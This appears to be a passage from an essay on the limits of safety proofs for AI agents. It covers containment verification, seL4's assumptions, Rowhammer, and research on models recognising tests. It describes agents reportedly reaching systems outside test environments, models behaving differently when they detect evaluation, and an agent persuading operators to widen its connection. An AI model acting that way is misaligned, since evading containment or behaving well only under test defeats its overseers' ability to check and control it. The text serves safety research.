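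*Containment Verification* (2026) applies this idea to software that surrounds an AI model. It proves that the software enforces its policy whatever action the AI chooses, so nobody has to trust the AI, its training or its prompts. The paper lists what people still have to trust, including the policy itself, the verification software and a small piece of connecting code. They also have to assume that every real effect on the outside world passes through the interface described in the proof, much as a calculation in mechanics assumes that no other forces act. If the computer has a network connection that the interface leaves out, the proof remains valid, but the AI can use the connection.

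Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits that do not depend on the state of the software. A fuse is a familiar example, but like the 36-kilojoule limit, it covers only what the device itself draws.

The best-known model for stating assumptions openly is seL4, the kernel of an operating system, which is the part that controls access to a computer's hardware. Its developers completed a machine-checked proof in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires, after about 20 person-years of work on the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite it as an achievement that took a "gargantuan effort". The project also publishes the assumptions behind its proofs:

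| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as specified, within its operating conditions | A faulty, overheated or tampered chip |
| The short parts written in assembly language are correct | A mistake in code outside the main proof |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Out-of-date data left in a cache |
| The start-up code loads the kernel correctly | An error before the kernel begins to run |
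| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved | A network card that overwrites the kernel |
| For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every channel through which information can flow | A program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption on the list is false, since real hardware has channels that the model leaves out. The proof still shows that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model.

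seL4's first assumption is a definite condition in the sense of Earman and colleagues, because it covers every hardware fault in a single phrase and refers to a written specification, but it is not easy to check. In 2014 researchers tested 129 memory modules and found that in 110 of them, repeatedly reading one row of cells could change data in neighbouring rows. Attackers soon learned to use this effect, now called Rowhammer, to take control of computers. A machine with such memory does not meet the assumption, even though the memory passed its manufacturer's tests.

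## AI agents that change the conditions a guarantee assumes

Rowhammer became dangerous because attackers used it on purpose. A heatwave would disturb whichever rows of memory happened to be weak, but an attacker chooses the row. Weather, dust and worn parts disturb a shielded system by chance, and engineers can estimate from experience how often. An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal, can disturb a shielded system differently. It can change the conditions a safety proof assumes, its search for good plans can lead it to rare exceptions, and it may behave differently when tested.

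### Conditions within the agent's reach

A comparative ceteris paribus clause requires other relevant quantities to stay constant, but only those that the cause does not influence. Many safety proofs similarly assume that certain conditions hold in a system's surroundings, and then show that whatever the system does is safe. They rely on the system not influencing those conditions.

Suppose an AI system sets a city's night-time electricity price, partly to encourage people to charge their cars. The main cable can carry 1,000 megawatts, and the city has never used more than 800 at night for anything else. Each pound off the price attracts 10 megawatts of charging. Engineers prove that the cable never overloads if other demand is at most 800 megawatts and the discount is at most 20 pounds. The proof is valid, but each pound off also adds 15 megawatts of other demand, because households run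 more heaters and washing machines. At the full discount, the cars use 200 megawatts and other demand can reach 1,100, for a total of 300 megawatts more than the cable can carry.

If X is the discount, Z the other demand and Y the total load, then

Y = aX + Z.

If other demand Z does not depend on the discount X, each extra pound of discount adds a = 10 megawatts to the load. If Z = Z₀ + cX, each extra pound adds a + c = 25 megawatts, and the largest safe discount is 8 pounds. "Other demand stays the same" was never a proper hedge for this system, because its own discount changes other demand. The figure of 800 megawatts also comes from years when nobody offered a discount, so Lucas's objection to forecasts based on past policy applies.

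Once the engineers know about the link, they can write it into the proof, but this gets harder as a system gains more ways to act. A thermostat affects one room, but an agent that can send messages, spend money and run programs can affect many of the things that a proof treats as fixed, possibly including the boundary around the agent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached computer systems outside the test environment.

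### Random and directed search

Suppose a guarantee fails under a condition that arises by chance once in a million trials. The probability of meeting the condition at least once in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ,

which is about 63 per cent for a million trials and 95 per cent for three million. The owners of a machine that makes a thousand trials a year could reasonably ignore it.

How much sooner a search finds the condition depends on the clues available. Suppose the condition is that 20 switches are all in the right position, which has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of happening at random. Trying every combination takes about half a million attempts on average, about half as many as random guessing. But if each attempt reveals how many switches are right, 21 attempts are enough, because the searcher can change one switch at a time and keep each change that raises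 the count.

In a real case described by Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. The number of users partly explains this, since a huge crowd makes many attempts even if nobody is skilful. But many users were also looking for a weakness and could see from each reply how close they had come.

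An agent that searches for the best option can find the exceptions to a regularity without anyone intending harm. Suppose a delivery robot's model of a warehouse is right about 999 routes and wrong about one, which it predicts will be the fastest because it wrongly treats the route as free of forklifts. A robot that picked routes at random would take the bad one about once in a thousand trips, but a robot that picks the route with the fastest predicted time takes it every time. Delgrange points out that existing estimates of a model's error often assume either that the data keep coming from the same distribution or that the agent has already explored everywhere. As an agent learns, it starts to visit other places, where the old error estimate no longer applies.

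An agent chooses its cases, as the smuggler chooses the islands with the fewest species, so a law about what normally happens gives little protection.

### People who respond to being classified

Ian Hacking described a related difficulty in the study of people. He distinguished indifferent kinds, such as quarks, which classification does not affect, from interactive kinds, whose members may change because of how others classify them. For example, calling someone a genius or a delinquent may change how other people treat her and how she sees herself, and then the description may no longer fit. Hacking called this a looping effect.

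Hacking's best-known example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and their patients typically had two or three personalities. By Hacking's account, the average had risen to 17 within about a decade. Patients learned from doctors, books and television what the condition was like, and doctors revised their description to match the new patients. Hacking argued that people are a moving target for researchers, partly because the research itself changes them. He did not conclude that the patients were pretending.

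People can also react to a study while it is going on. The Hawthorne effect is named after a factory near Chicago whose workers supposedly produced more because researchers were watching them. Demand characteristics are cues that let volunteers guess what an experimenter hopes to find. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares both to evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested.

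A loop like Hacking's is possible for AI models too, because people publish descriptions of tests and later models may learn from them. The evidence that this happens is only indirect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that two models distinguished test questions from ordinary requests before their developers trained them to act as assistants. The models may have learned this from text about tests, or they may only have learned that exam questions look different from conversation.

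### How well AI models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognizes tests by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

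Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and better controls. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. They also found a flaw in earlier methods. About 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed came from which AI model had taken part in them, so a study can partly measure a model's reaction to another model's style. Because the models were asked directly, the results do not show whether they notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice.

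Some of this ability may amount to recognising a format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 openly available models, of which 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.71 on chat transcripts. When the researchers used prompts in which a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like an exam question, the best score fell to 0.62, and some models that had done well dropped to about 0.5. But which cue a model reacts to hardly matters for the validity of a test. If the format alone changes a model's behaviour, its behaviour in tests with that format is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

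A model's answers are also an unreliable sign of what it has registered. Heidari and colleagues searched the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separated test prompts from real ones. They found one in every model, with a best score above 0.7. But when they gave the models 1,000 test prompts and sampled three answers to each, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

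### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A test that a model recognises can still be informative if the model behaves the same way in real use. If the model behaves differently, the error can be large. Suppose a model complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests from real users. It recognises nine tests out of ten and refuses those, but treats the rest like real requests. It will then comply with only 0.5 per cent of the test requests, and its developers will underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten.

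The measured effects are smaller than this and differ in direction. Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 pairs of requests, identical except that one version described the situation as real and the other as hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5 per cent of the real cases and 10.7 per cent of the hypothetical ones. They also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when it added that the situation was real. Telling models that they were being tested therefore reduced compliance on average, but so did telling them that the situation was real. A model that recognises a test could look safer or less safe than it is.

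In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 stated significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model because its frequent remarks about being tested would have made the results unreliable.

Some researchers try to remove the effect by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Anthropic found that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in one of its earlier models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. That could mean the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. But Anthropic also suggested that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots people who want to misuse it, and that it would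 do the same with real users.

Feng and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such experiments. They found 5,000 units in an open model, QwQ-32B, whose activity changed when the model's written reasoning mentioned a test, and they held those units at their ordinary level. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of those remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall in refusals, while about half of the fall came from the same units' direct contribution to refusing. The intervention therefore weakened the model's caution as well as its recognition of tests, so the result does not cleanly measure how the model treats real users.

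Testers can also make tests harder to recognise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a tool that simulates realistic conditions of use. This should help, but a test that the current model cannot recognise may be obvious to the next one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness the "blind spot of any behavioral instrument". A proof about a program has the advantage that it does not depend on how the program behaved in a trial. But nobody can yet prove much about the overall behaviour of large language models, so a world model that contains one has to describe it from test results.

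### Surroundings that adapt

A machine's surroundings can also respond to it even when it does nothing unusual. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars that always give way. Suppose a driverless car travels at 20 metres per second and takes half a second to react. If another driver pulls in front at the same speed and immediately brakes as hard as the car can, the car needs a gap of at least 10 metres to avoid a collision. Its makers may have watched traffic for a year and never seen anyone pull in with a gap of less than 15 metres. Once drivers learn that the car always gives way, some may leave only 8 metres, and a proof of safety that assumes at least 10 no longer applies.

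Dalrymple and colleagues expect such changes. They write that because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, we should "*assume*" that the conditions of use will drift away from those of the tests. They offer this as a reason to prefer proofs to testing. It is an equally good reason to distrust a world model whose figures date from before the system was used, unless the model allows for much more than its builders have seen.

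Changes in traffic are easier to handle than an agent's search for exceptions. Traffic usually takes months to change and the change involves many people, so a manufacturer that records the gaps can see them shrinking from 15 metres to 12 and slow its cars before the gaps reach 10. An agent may act on an exception the first time it finds one.

### Proofs against every adversary

Cryptographers have long had to deal with opponents who search for weaknesses. They do not ask how a typical opponent behaves. They define a class of adversaries and try to prove that none of them can succeed, in the form

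for every adversary in class C, the probability of breaking the system is at most ε.

The adversary chooses the inputs, so the proof does not depend on which inputs are common.

The strongest example is the one-time pad. The sender writes a message m as a string of zeros and ones and draws a random key k of the same length. She flips each digit of m where k has a one, and sends the result, c = m ⊕ k. For any c, each possible message corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. An eavesdropper who intercepts c therefore learns nothing about m beyond its length, however intelligent he is and however many computers he has.

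The proof still assumes that the key is random, that it stays secret and that nobody uses it twice. If someone does use it twice, the eavesdropper can combine the two intercepted texts, and the key cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

When two messages are encrypted with the same one-time pad key, combining the encrypted texts cancels the key. The result depends only on the two messages, and a skilled codebreaker can often separate them. During the Second World War, a Soviet producer of one-time pads printed some of the key pages twice, and American codebreakers managed to read parts of many secret messages. This was not an exception to the theorem that one-time pads are secure, because the theorem assumes that each key is used only once.

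Most modern encryption uses short keys, and its security guarantee covers only adversaries with limited computing power. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. With a good cipher, a nearly correct guess also gives no clue to the right key. But the guarantee depends on unproved mathematical assumptions, such as that certain problems have no efficient solution. It also depends on what adversaries can observe. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. The proofs had covered adversaries who saw messages but not those who could also time the computer.

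A proof of this form can protect a particular thing, such as a secret or a bank's records, from an AI agent. Like the proofs about containment software, it holds whatever the agent does through a stated interface, so the agent gains nothing by searching that interface for a way in or by behaving well in tests. It also assumes, as they do, that the agent has no other way in.

It is much harder to prove that one agent is harmless to every system than to prove that one system is safe from every agent. A proof that no program can corrupt a bank's records needs a model of the bank's computer, while a proof that a certain program will never corrupt anyone's records needs a model of every computer the program can reach, including faults their owners have not discovered. The cryptographic approach works best for people defending something they designed themselves.

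### Limits on what an agent can do

Some limits hold whatever an agent does, because they follow from physics. Examples are the energy limit on a device that draws 10 watts and the limit on how much data a connection can carry. If the only connection to an AI system carries at most 100 bits per second, the system can send at most 360,000 bits in an hour, or about 20 pages of text. Clever programming can fit more meaning into those bits, but it cannot increase their number.

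The limit restricts only the quantity of information, and a short message can have large consequences, such as an order to close a valve, which takes a few dozen bits. The limit also holds only if there is no other connection and nobody installs a faster one. An agent cannot change the laws behind the limit, but it may be able to influence the setup they apply to, for example by persuading its operators that a faster line would be useful. Engineers therefore have to protect the setup as well as calculate the limit.

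### Narrower uses

Developers can also restrict where a system works and what it can affect. Driverless trains have carried passengers since the early 1980s, decades before driverless taxis, largely because their tracks keep other traffic out. In Cartwright's terms, the railway is a nomological machine, and the track, fences and signals are its shielding. A narrow use also makes tests more trustworthy, because a trial run can be identical to an ordinary journey, so the system can't tell that it is being tested.

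Restricting an AI agent to conditions that a proof covers makes it less useful, just as a train confined to its track cannot take a passenger to her door. A general agent is valuable largely because it can handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, but each new task or tool adds conditions that the proof has to cover. The restriction also has to last. Suppose a warehouse lets its robots work only behind a gate. If the robots always stop for people, staff may start propping the gate open to save time, which makes the proof's assumption that nobody enters false even though the robots have done nothing wrong. The managers can fit an alarm to the gate, but they will also need to know whether people respond to it.
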